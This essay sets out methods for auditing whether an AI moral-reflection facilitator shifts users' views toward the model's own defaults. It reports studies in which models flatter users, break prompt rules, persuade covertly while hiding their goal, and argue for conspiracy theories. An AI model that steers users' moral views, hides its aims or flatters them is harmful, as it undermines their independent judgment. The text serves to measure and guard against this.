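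The coder therefore needs a "no position stated" option. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will otherwise make a judgment about every conversation, however little evidence it contains. In its hypothetical example, Claude has to state each user's attitude toward running, and concludes that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running.

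The auditor can also code which conflicts the facilitator raised, which of two conflicting beliefs it asked the user to explain, and how many words it spent on each side. Suppose 600 users of the invented app hold the conflicting views about pigs and dogs, and the facilitator asks 330 of them (55%) to explain the rating for meat and the other 270 to explain the principle. The standard error is 2 percentage points, so the tilt is about 2.5 standard errors from an even split. This measure doesn't require guessing what anyone believes, but a slant in the guidance may or may not have moved users. Some users may also have invited the question about meat by how they described their views, so the auditor should compare conversations in which users had said nearly the same thing.

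The coder should also record who first mentioned each consideration. In *Values in the Wild*, Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of the conversations where it supported the user's stated values. The labels did not record who expressed the value first, so the figure can't show whether Claude picked up the value from the user or the reverse.

### A career-reflection agent coded turn by turn

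In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) coded all 17,930 turns of the conversations between 185 people and a career-reflection agent running on GPT-4o. The method would suit a moral reflection app, although the study was about careers and did not look for drift toward the model's values. The conversations came from a trial that Soh and colleagues ran twice, first with 165 students and then with 277 people recruited online across the United States. They randomly assigned participants to spend four days on career questions with the agent or to answer nearly identical questions in an online form.

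The researchers defined nine moves the agent could make, including praise, challenges and demands for a decision. Two people independently coded 100 agent turns and 100 participant turns. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for agreement no better than chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was at least 0.65 on 10 of the 12 codes. The researchers then tested four language models on the turns where both people had agreed, and chose the best-suited model for each code. The choice mattered for challenges, on which Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.85 and the other three scored between 0.20 and 0.39. The two people also agreed least on challenges (0.34), partly because kappa tends to be low for rare events.

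The agent mostly followed instructions that were easy to check. In the second study, 72% of its replies kept to the two-sentence limit. The prompt also told it not to be overly agreeable, but it praised or reassured participants in 51.7% of its turns, or about a third when the researchers excluded brief openers such as "Great". It challenged participants in 1.2% of its turns, although the prompt told it to ask gently challenging questions. The rate was 1.1% in the first study, where the prompt had not asked for challenges.

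The agent still broke some checkable rules. The first study's prompt required it to ask one question at a time and to collect at least 15 responses per session, but about 40% of its turns contained several questions, and only 7% of sessions reached 15 responses. An instruction to "remain neutral" in an app's prompt is therefore no evidence that its facilitator is neutral. An auditor can at least count how often the facilitator follows a rule such as "ask the user to explain both conflicting beliefs".

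The trial assigned people at random, so it can support a causal claim about the agent as a whole. In the second study, people who used the agent finished slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than people who used the form, with standardized differences of 0.04 to 0.08. Dropout weakens this claim somewhat, since 224 of the 277 people completed the trial.

Nepal and colleagues did not randomize what the agent did within a conversation, so the links between particular moves and outcomes are only correlations. For example, participants whom the agent praised more also reported more career doubt, but the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for initial doubt, because the agent had given more praise to people who were already doubtful.

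Among the 107 participants in the second study with complete data, those whom the agent asked to decide more often ended with more doubt (standardized coefficient 0.25, adjusted for initial doubt, age and gender). This was the only one of 32 such associations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But the agent also asked hesitant people more often. About 15% of the replies to its demands for a decision did not give one, and it then almost always asked again. Hesitant people may have become more doubtful anyway, and adjusting for initial doubt would only partly account for that.

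Nepal and colleagues suggest that repeated asking explains the trial's result, because the form asked for each decision only once. But the number of repeated demands was more weakly associated with doubt (0.12, not significant), and in the first study the association for all demands was 0.10, well within chance. They call decision pressure a candidate explanation, which seems right. Testing it would require randomly assigning people to an agent that asks once or one that asks repeatedly.

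The comparison between the two prompts isn't causal either. The praise rate fell from 84% to 52% under the second prompt, which discouraged praise more firmly, but the participants had changed too.

### Other explanations for a change in the logs

A model that responds to hesitation will also respond to moral views. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a classifier found sycophantic behavior in 18% of conversations where people pushed back against Claude and 9% of those where they didn't. In the invented app, a user who is already becoming stricter about meat might lead the facilitator to ask more about animals. Questions about animals would then correlate with stricter views in the logs, even if the questions had no effect on those views.

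People also choose which model to use. If one model's users are more opposed to factory farming than another's, the reason may be that vegetarians prefer it. Comparing users with their own earlier positions removes differences in their starting views, but it doesn't account for how their views were already changing. For example, someone who has just decided to give up meat may look for an app to help them think about it.

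A user may also repeat the facilitator's wording without adopting its view. Someone who writes "I suppose it's needless suffering" right after the model used the words "needless suffering" may only be acknowledging the point. Nepal and colleagues measured how much of each participant turn overlapped with the agent's two preceding turns. Only two of 6,491 turns overlapped by more than 20%, so copying can't explain much in their data. This check wouldn't detect agreement expressed in different words. An audit should also examine what users say several turns later.

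Users who leave early can create a false drift even if the auditor compares only users with both an early and a late position. Suppose 1,000 people use the invented app, and half move one point toward the model's default while half move one point away, so the average change is zero. If a third of those moving away get annoyed and quit before they state a final position, the comparison includes 500 people who moved toward the default and about 333 who moved away, and it shows an average drift of about 0.2 points toward the default.

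The coder may share the facilitator's lean. *Values in the Wild* acknowledges this risk, since Claude models labeled Claude's own conversations. If a coder rates every user half a point stricter than they are, the error cancels when the auditor subtracts the early estimate from the late one. But when users grow less certain, the coder's default can distort the measured change. Suppose a user first says that eating factory-farmed meat is fine and later says, "I'm less sure than I was." A coder whose default is 8 might rate the later statement 6, while one whose default is 3 might rate it 4.

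The auditor can check for this problem by giving the coder mirrored statements, such as "I'm less sure than I was that it's fine" and "I'm less sure than I was that it's wrong". The two ratings should be about equally far from the midpoint, on opposite sides. People with varied moral views should also code a sample of the messages, without knowing which messages came early or which model the user had talked with. Agreement between two coding models is weaker evidence, because both may have the same bias.

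Even a perfectly coded log doesn't show what users would have thought without the conversation. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance.

### Experiments a provider can run

A provider can do much better than an outside auditor with a log, because it decides which model each user gets. It could randomly assign 1% of users to a different facilitator, keep them on it for several weeks, and compare their drift scores with everyone else's. With a million users, that makes 10,000 in the small group. The minimum detectable effect with 80% power is

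2.8 × √(1/10,000 + 1/990,000) = 0.028 standard deviations,

which is far smaller than most trials with recruited participants could detect. The provider should assign users rather than conversations, because someone who meets both facilitators will carry the influence of one into conversations with the other. It should also use only versions that it would be willing to release. Deliberately slanted versions belong in a study with consent and debriefing.

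This experiment compares two facilitators, so it can't reveal a lean they share. To detect one, the provider needs some users who don't have a facilitator. It could delay access for a random group of new users by two weeks and survey everyone at the end of the delay. Or it could randomly invite some users to try the reflection feature. Suppose the invitation raises the share who use it from 10% to 30%, and the invited group's average rating is 0.04 points higher. If the invitation affects ratings only by getting people to use the feature, the effect on those it persuaded is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2 points. The invitation changes the behavior of only a fifth of the people invited, so this design needs about 25 times as many users as one that assigns the feature directly.

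An auditor can also estimate how a model update affects drift if the update reaches some users before others. Suppose a new model reaches half of the invented app's users two weeks early. Their average drift score per session rises from 0.30 to 0.45, while the average for users still on the old model rises from 0.28 to 0.33. The update's estimated effect is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if paying customers got the update first. The auditor can check whether the two groups' scores moved in parallel in earlier weeks, but it's better for the provider to choose at random who gets the update first.

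An update may also change the length or warmth of replies. To separate these effects from the effect of the model's values, the auditor can measure the defaults of both versions before the update. If the default on promises differs by three points between the versions and the default on lying is the same, the change in values should mainly affect users' views on promises.

The evidence is much weaker when everyone gets an update at once. Sharma and colleagues analyzed conversations that Claude users had submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions rose, particularly after May 2025, around the time Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released. The researchers make no causal claim. Different kinds of people may have begun sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave the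 potentially distorting conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, so an auditor can't expect user satisfaction to fall when a facilitator has too much influence.

Short surveys can replace the coder's guesses about what users believe. The provider could ask a random sample of users to rate one of the 20 questions, chosen at random, before a conversation and again a few days later. If only 5% of users in the experiment with the 1% group answer, the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.028 to about 0.13 standard deviations. Users who answer may also differ from those who don't, but the provider can use the logs to check whether the two groups had similar conversations.

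### Getting access to the data

Outside auditors usually need a company's permission. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR designed their own studies of Claude conversations. Each group received results based on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people misuse Claude, but they were free to publish unflattering findings.

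A drift audit could work under similar restrictions, because the auditor doesn't need to read anyone's conversation. For each arm and question, the auditor needs only the number of users, their average drift score and its standard deviation. Checking the coder's scores is harder, because someone has to compare them with the conversations. Anthropic had researchers test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. So a drift auditor would want the company to let a few users volunteer their conversations for people to code.

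The pilot also had gaps that matter for detecting drift. One study sampled conversations from before and after a model release, but each study drew a fresh random sample, and Anthropic had not yet supported research that follows the same users over time. The pilot also excluded conversations from business customers and from apps that use Claude through its programming interface. If the invented app used Claude this way, the auditor would have to ask the app's makers for its conversations.

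Participation was voluntary, and Anthropic chose groups it already knew. Some companies are legally required to share data. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. It covers only services that the European Commission has designated, and the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a small reflection app would be exempt.

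### Simulated users

Some tests use user messages written in advance. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) contains 2,400 histories of imaginary users talking with an assistant over 10 to 50 sessions. People wrote 40% of the histories and a language model wrote the rest. Between sessions, the user might keep the same view, revise it because of new evidence, contradict an earlier statement, or face conversational pressure without new evidence. Human annotators recorded the user's position after each session on scales from −1 to 1. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read the sessions and predicted those positions.

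With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 out of 1 on tracking revisions based on evidence and 0.61 on resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Myakala and colleagues conclude that models which personalize more also drift more, and that production models are already reinforcing users' beliefs. Their experiment can't show the second because the conversations were written beforehand, so the tested models couldn't influence a user.

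The drift score is also flawed. It is 1 minus the similarity between the directions of the model's predicted change and the user's recorded change. If the recorded position doesn't change, the model gets a perfect 1 however far its prediction moved. If the user's position changes slightly, a model that predicts the change exactly gets 0. For an auditor, histories with known positions are more useful for testing the coder, which also has to infer what a user believes.

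Other simulations let language models reply as users, and these models bring their own leanings. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, gave pairs of simulated people opposing or similar opinions on 12 topics and had them talk for five rounds. Leaving out some smaller effects, their model of how an opinion changes is

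change = α × (partner's position − own position) + β × (default − own position),

where α is the strength of the partner's influence and β is the pull of the language model's own default. In most of the six models tested, the pull of the default was the strongest effect, and opinions settled after one or two rounds.

This makes it easy to mistake a simulated user's lean for the facilitator's influence. Suppose a simulated user of the invented app starts at 3 on factory farming, and the facilitator and the model playing the user both have a default of 8. If the facilitator expresses its default, both gaps are 5 points, and the change is 5 × (α + β). A one-point rise could come entirely from the facilitator (α = 0.2), entirely from the simulated user (β = 0.2), or from both. Brockers and colleagues could separate the two effects because they assigned each partner five different starting opinions.

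Having simulated users answer the questions again without a conversation doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten simulated people discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. They use "alignment drift" to mean that a simulated person abandons an assigned opinion, which is different from directional drift among real users. After each round, the simulated people rated six statements, three worded for subsidies and three against. Other groups rated the same statements without discussion.

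When the researchers assigned strong opinions, every simulated person stayed on the assigned side without discussion in all five models tested. With discussion, the share who stayed was still 100% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash but fell to 90% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 60% for Claude Opus 5. An audit that used Claude Opus 5 to simulate users could therefore find a stable control arm and large changes after conversations. It could then attribute those changes to a persuasive facilitator, even though many of them happened because users simulated by that model readily abandon assigned views. With milder opinions, some models' simulated people changed their views even without discussion. The standard deviation of opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 and rose from 0.47 to 0.60 for GPT-4.1.

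The study had only three to five runs per condition and no facilitator or human users, so its results are weak evidence about people. But the models differed enough that an audit should use several of them as simulated users and pair each one with every facilitator. The invented results below show average movement toward the recorded direction.

| Model playing the user | Facilitator A | Facilitator B |
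|---|---|---|
| Model P | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Model Q | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Users played by P move 0.9 points further than users played by Q with either facilitator. The difference between the facilitators is 0.2 in both rows, so it probably reflects the facilitators rather than the simulated users. It isn't an estimate of how much the facilitators would move real people, who may be more or less persuadable than either model.

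### Choosing what to test with people

Simulations make it practical to try many questions and conditions before a human trial. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements to generate hypotheses. They varied whether an AI adviser agreed with the user, disagreed or stayed neutral, and what it knew about the user. Knowing the user's profile made the adviser more influential when it took a side, and a neutral adviser had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups. Given the first result, an auditor could design a human trial that includes a facilitator with access to user profiles.

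For the invented app, the auditor might run 200 candidate questions through several pairs of facilitators and simulated users. Questions on which no facilitator makes a difference may be poor choices, perhaps because nearly all the ratings are 0 or 10. The simulations may also suggest a direction unrelated to the model's default, such as users becoming more concerned with personal success. The auditor can record that direction before the human trial and test it there. The trial should also include some questions drawn at random from the 200, so that it doesn't test only the most sensitive ones.

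If the auditor only needs to know how facilitators behave, it is better to avoid simulated replies. The auditor can take the opening of a real conversation, with permission, and have each facilitator write the next message, so that they all respond to the same user. Anthropic's study of personal guidance used a similar method to test new Claude models, continuing real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Anyone who copies this method should also rerun the old model, because conversations chosen for a model's failures are subject to regression to the mean. For a drift audit, randomly chosen openings are better, and the auditor can rewrite each one so that the user holds the opposite view. If a facilitator asks for reasons much more often when the user defends eating meat than when the user condemns it, the auditor has found a specific slant to test in a human trial.

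## Telling bias from better reasoning

Suppose the invented app's audit finds that the facilitator raised ratings of factory farming by 0.2 points compared with reading a fixed text and writing alone. The app's makers could reply that the facilitator told users things they didn't know about how pigs live, and that most people who thought about the subject for longer would become stricter too. A critic could answer that it dwelt on the pigs and covered the price of food only briefly. Either explanation fits the 0.2-point increase, and both may be partly true, because a slanted facilitator can push users toward a view that has good arguments behind it.

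An audit can collect evidence on whether good reasons or the model's bias changed users' views, though it can't settle how wrong factory farming is. If good reasons changed their views, people who reflect at length without a model should move the same way, and users should move less when the facilitator leaves the reasons out. It should also be harder to move users in the opposite direction, and they should keep most of their revisions after learning which way the model leans.

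### Long reflection without a model

A control group that writes alone shows the effect of 20 minutes of thought, but people writing alone rarely come up with facts and objections they have never heard. The auditor needs to know what users would conclude after longer and better-informed reflection.

Theory can't settle whether a shift in users' moral judgments reflects bias or better reasoning. A prominent theory in moral psychology holds that careful thinking makes people more utilitarian by overriding an automatic reluctance to break moral rules. But the evidence is mixed. Some experiments that rushed participants reduced utilitarian judgments, while others increased them or left them unchanged, according to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports that people in that study who thought about the reasons for their choices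 gave more weight to moral norms, while their sensitivity to consequences stayed the same. So if a model's defaults are strict about promises, users might move toward them just by reflecting.

*DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), uses deliberative polls as its human standard. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls at Stanford. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered 12 topics, six of them about how chatbots should behave and the rest about taxes, benefits, voting and energy.

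The researchers then had 4,088 US participants rate, from 0 to 10, the proposals on one topic, talk with one of six models, such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or Grok 4, and rate the proposals again. The models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. Participants started with a suggested message asking the model to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views, which makes the study closer to guided reflection than most persuasion experiments are. A randomly chosen quarter of participants talked about travel instead.

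Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This association was significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), and it persisted within each party and among people with different starting views. There was no significant association in the travel group (p = 0.46 and 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence was broadly desirable.

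The result is some evidence for the better-reasons explanation, since the poll participants had moved in similar directions without a model. But a correlation can miss a bias that shifts every answer in the same direction. Suppose human deliberation changes support for three proposals by −0.2, 0 and +0.2 points, and conversations with a model change it by +0.3, +0.5 and +0.7. The correlation is perfect, although the model has added half a point to the change for each proposal. The study also didn't compare participants' changes with the models' defaults, so it can't show whether people moved toward the polls' results or toward the models.

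The travel group is not ideal for this purpose either. It was a third the size of the discussion group, so its average changes had standard errors about 1.7 times as large, which makes an association harder to detect. Its members also didn't spend ten minutes thinking about the proposals, so a difference between the groups could come from the models or from reflection itself.

The six models' effects did not differ significantly overall, even though participants rated GPT-5 well below the others on most measures. The effects differed on one topic, emissions targets (p = 0.01), but this difference was not significant after correction for testing 12 topics. Similar effects could mean that the models offered the same good reasons or that they shared a bias. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed moderate differences between models.

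The conversations and the polls affected disagreement differently. After the conversations, the standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the conversations (+0.03). The increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the models may not have caused it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why disagreement did not shrink, but they did not test this. People in a discussion group may also move closer together partly to get along, which would not make the polls' result better reasoned.

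The researchers acknowledge several limits. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is free of bias. Deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are from the United States. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. If a model improved on a poll by giving people information that the poll's participants lacked, a comparison with the poll would count this against the model.

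A more basic objection is that matching a human process doesn't show that the reasons were good. If the people who wrote the briefing materials and the people whose writing trained the models had similar views, the polls and models could share a bias. People may also give in to a confident neighbor in a poll or to a confident chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues say that similar changes can come from different mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

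The invented app's auditor could recruit a separate group to spend a day discussing the 20 questions, using briefings written jointly by people who disagree. Suppose this group's ratings of factory farming rise by 0.3 points relative to people who read and wrote alone, and the ratings of the facilitator's users rise by 0.2. This would be evidence that the users changed their ratings because of better reasons rather than the model's lean. The model's default is more lenient than the average user on breaking a promise to help a stranger, so if the discussion group became 0.1 points stricter on that question while the facilitator's users became 0.2 points more lenient, the difference would suggest that the model's lean had influenced the users.

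With all 20 questions, the auditor can run a regression that predicts the facilitator's effect on each question from the discussion group's change and the direction of the model's default. If the direction still predicts the effect after accounting for the discussion group's change, the model's lean is the more likely explanation. But a group of a few hundred people gives noisy estimates, so the regression will underestimate how much the group's changes explain. If good reasons and the model's defaults usually point the same way, some of the movement that good reasons caused will then look like bias.

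### Recommendations without reasons

An experimenter can also vary the reasons while keeping the recommendation the same. In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, 663 people in the UK rated a dilemma, such as the one about selling a laptop to an uncle, and rated it again after a chatbot recommended the selfish option. One group received ordinary reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for an upgrade and that the uncle would probably understand. Another received the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, to keep the text about as long. A third received the absurd reasons about sentient laptops.

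The chatbot's recommendation alone moved ratings 6.9 points toward the selfish option on the 100-point scale. The published averages imply that the recommendation with ordinary reasons moved them about 9.9 points, which was not significantly more than the recommendation alone. The absurd reasons moved ratings the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot's recommendation as long as its justification seems good enough.

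Their second experiment, with 490 people, fits this explanation. Some participants first used a chatbot that gave useless advice, such as daily interpretive dance as a way to get members of a group project to do their share. They trusted it less than other participants trusted a sensible chatbot, but its later advice on the dilemma was not detectably less persuasive.

The experiment is good evidence that a recommendation can move people without a supporting argument, but weak evidence that arguments add nothing. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the 95% interval for what the reasons added runs from about −1 to 7 points, so they could have doubled the effect of the recommendation. The reasons were also not very strong. In the first experiment, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. And the "neutral"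 restatement reminded people that they could get $300 for the laptop, which is the main reason to break the promise.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a larger sample in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Their 1,269 participants considered the footbridge dilemma after reading a single answer that advised for or against pushing the man. About half saw ChatGPT's argument along with the advice, and the others saw only the advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table gives the share of each group who judged it right to push the man.

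| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Advice had a large effect in every row, and adding an argument did not increase it. For advice attributed to ChatGPT, the argument probably added no more than about 3 points. Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are unpleasant and that any advice offers a way out. However, they tested only one dilemma, with short arguments that ChatGPT wrote in December 2022. They also analyzed only participants who later correctly remembered the advice and its source, and these participants may have been more influenced than those who forgot.

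In both studies, participants' opinions of the reasons were a poor guide to how much the reasons affected them. In the footbridge experiment, participants who saw an argument found the advice more plausible but were no more likely to follow it. In the laptop experiment, people who received ordinary reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink their answer, but their ratings did not move detectably further. So the auditor should not take it as proof that an argument caused a revision when a user of the invented app explains the revision well or says the argument was convincing.

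Both studies tested advice, though, and a facilitator gives users no explicit recommendation to defer to. Having to produce their own reasons may also make users more resistant to influence. But they may guess from the facilitator's questions which answer it favors and defer to that. Neither study shows which happens.

To find out whether new considerations or deference caused the drift, the auditor could randomly assign the invented app's users to three versions of the facilitator. The first can introduce new considerations, the second can only ask about what the user has already said, and the third works like the second but mentions once, without giving reasons, that it leans toward stricter ratings. If only the first version shifts users' ratings, the considerations are probably responsible. If the third shifts them as far as the first, deference could explain the whole drift.

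This test can mislead in two ways. A facilitator that is not allowed to introduce anything new is probably duller, so users may think less, and the test will then count the effect of attention as an effect of the considerations. If the first version introduces only considerations that favor strictness, the test will count the drift as an effect of reasons, even though the selection of those reasons was biased.

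### Steering the model the other way

The auditor can check for one-sided selection by steering two versions of the facilitator in opposite directions. Suppose that good reasons for strictness raise ratings by the same amount whichever version a user gets, and that the steering adds an equal push up or down:

change with the strict version = merits + slant

change with the lenient version = merits − slant.

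The effect of the merits is then the average of the two changes, and the effect of the slant is half the difference between them. In the four-arm example for the invented app, ratings rose 0.7 points with the strict version and fell 0.5 with the lenient one, relative to the fixed text. The merits therefore account for 0.1 and the slant for 0.6, so users mostly moved in the direction the model steered them. If ratings had instead risen by 0.5 with the lenient version, the merits would account for 0.6 and the slant for 0.1, and users would have become stricter almost regardless of which version they saw.

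The steered chatbots in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* and in the study by Teng and colleagues moved moral judgments in opposite directions. But nobody knows which side had the better arguments, so these studies don't show how well the test works.

Conspiracy theories provide a better check, because the evidence usually favors one side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference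 in size between the two effects was well within what chance could produce.

Equal movement therefore doesn't show which side has better reasons, or whether their reasons are equally good. If the invented app's users move equally far in both directions, its makers can't cite the drift toward the model as evidence that the model is right, although it may be.

The results changed when the researchers told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. An auditor should give the steered facilitators the same restriction and check their factual claims, because invented facts can hide a real difference in merits. The restriction doesn't remove every misleading argument. A model can still choose true facts that suggest a false conclusion, and the 4.6-point rise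 came mostly from false theories.

Part of the new asymmetry arose because the model did not always follow its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to support a theory, it didn't, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Among comparable conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against the theory was still more effective, but only by 3.1 points (p = 0.045). In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 complied with only 21% of requests to promote a theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points in the group where it was supposed to rise. If a model similarly refused to give much attention to farmers' livelihoods, the invented app's test would make the case for strictness look stronger. The auditor should therefore have people with varied moral views, who don't know the instructions, check whether each version favored its assigned side.

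Unequal movement can also come from where users start. Across all participants in the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, ratings changed by an average of 22.2 points after selfish advice and 14.8 after altruistic advice, ignoring direction. The difference may only reflect that participants had more room to move toward the selfish end, but an auditor using the swap test would conclude that selfishness has the better arguments. To reduce this problem, the auditor can choose questions on which the average user starts near the midpoint.

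Even a well-run swap measures how easily users can be led, not how much of the deployed model's drift comes from its lean. In the example, the slant of 0.6 comes from versions that the auditor deliberately steered. The deployed model's drift is only 0.2 points, and merits of 0.1 could account for half of it.

The auditor can learn more by having each user talk with the oppositely steered version after the second ratings, then rate the questions again. If both groups end up with similar ratings, the order made little difference, which is what we would expect if users weighed all the considerations. If their ratings end up far apart, the first or last conversation had a lasting advantage. In the first conspiracy experiment, a conversation that corrected the model's false claims lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. This is reassuring, but the correction always came last, which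 may have added to its effect.

### Telling users which way the model leans

Users can also help separate bias from good reasons if they know how the facilitator might be biased. A user who learns that it favors strict answers can reconsider whether its questions about pigs were fair. Revisions that rest on good reasons should mostly survive this, and should survive more often than revisions that depended on trusting the facilitator to be neutral.

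The disclosure experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, gives an idea of how much a warning can matter. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked with a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. One group saw no notice, a second saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. The software running the chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt.

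The label made practically no difference, probably because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked with an AI. The full disclosure cut the shift in attitudes roughly in half. Compared with the label, it reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% interval: 4.4 to 9.3). The researchers found no evidence that the reduction depended on participants' prior support for the policy.

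Disclosure removed half of the effect, but that split may not separate manipulation from good reasons. Participants who saw the instructions also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, so some may have rejected sound arguments because they disliked being a target. Others may have stayed under the chatbot's influence despite the warning. The experiment also can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, because everyone in the third group learned the chatbot's position, method and secrecy at once. A notice about a facilitator's unintended lean would need to be milder and would probably have a smaller effect.

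Warning people about an AI's bias does not always stop it from influencing them. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested autocomplete suggestions that favored one side of an issue. People who wrote with the assistant moved toward its position, and most did not notice its bias. Warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

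That warning may have been too general, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people exactly which position to expect. Or people may stop thinking of a view as the machine's once they have put it into their own words. This explanation fits the finding that the assistant's suggestions had more influence than the same suggestions shown as static text. It is a particular concern for a reflection app, because a facilitator gets users to state reasons in their own words. A revision that persists after a warning may have become a habit of phrasing rather than a considered view.

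For the invented app, the notice should be specific and appear after the second ratings. It could state that the conversation or text may have favored stricter answers on factory farming, and list the considerations that received less attention. Users would then rate the question again. The auditor should show the notice to a random half of the facilitator's users and a random half of the people who read the fixed text, because any suggestion that their answer is too strict may lead people to lower it.

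Suppose that without the notice, ratings rise by 0.6 points with the facilitator and 0.4 with the text, so the drift is 0.2. If the notice lowers the facilitator's rise to 0.48 and leaves the text's at 0.40, the drift falls to 0.08, which favors the model's lean as the explanation. If the notice lowers the rises to 0.48 and 0.28, the drift is still 0.2, and the users were just responding to the notice. This test needs several times as many users as the main audit because it compares one drift with another.

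Asking users which revisions they would have made anyway is much easier but unreliable. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), an earlier study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, found that participants underestimated the influence of advice they knew came from a chatbot. The researchers told the University of Southern Denmark that most participants thought they would have made the same judgment without it. But the judgments they said they would have made alone also differed according to the advice they had received. The auditor should therefore rely on comparing how ratings change among users who saw the notice and users who did not.
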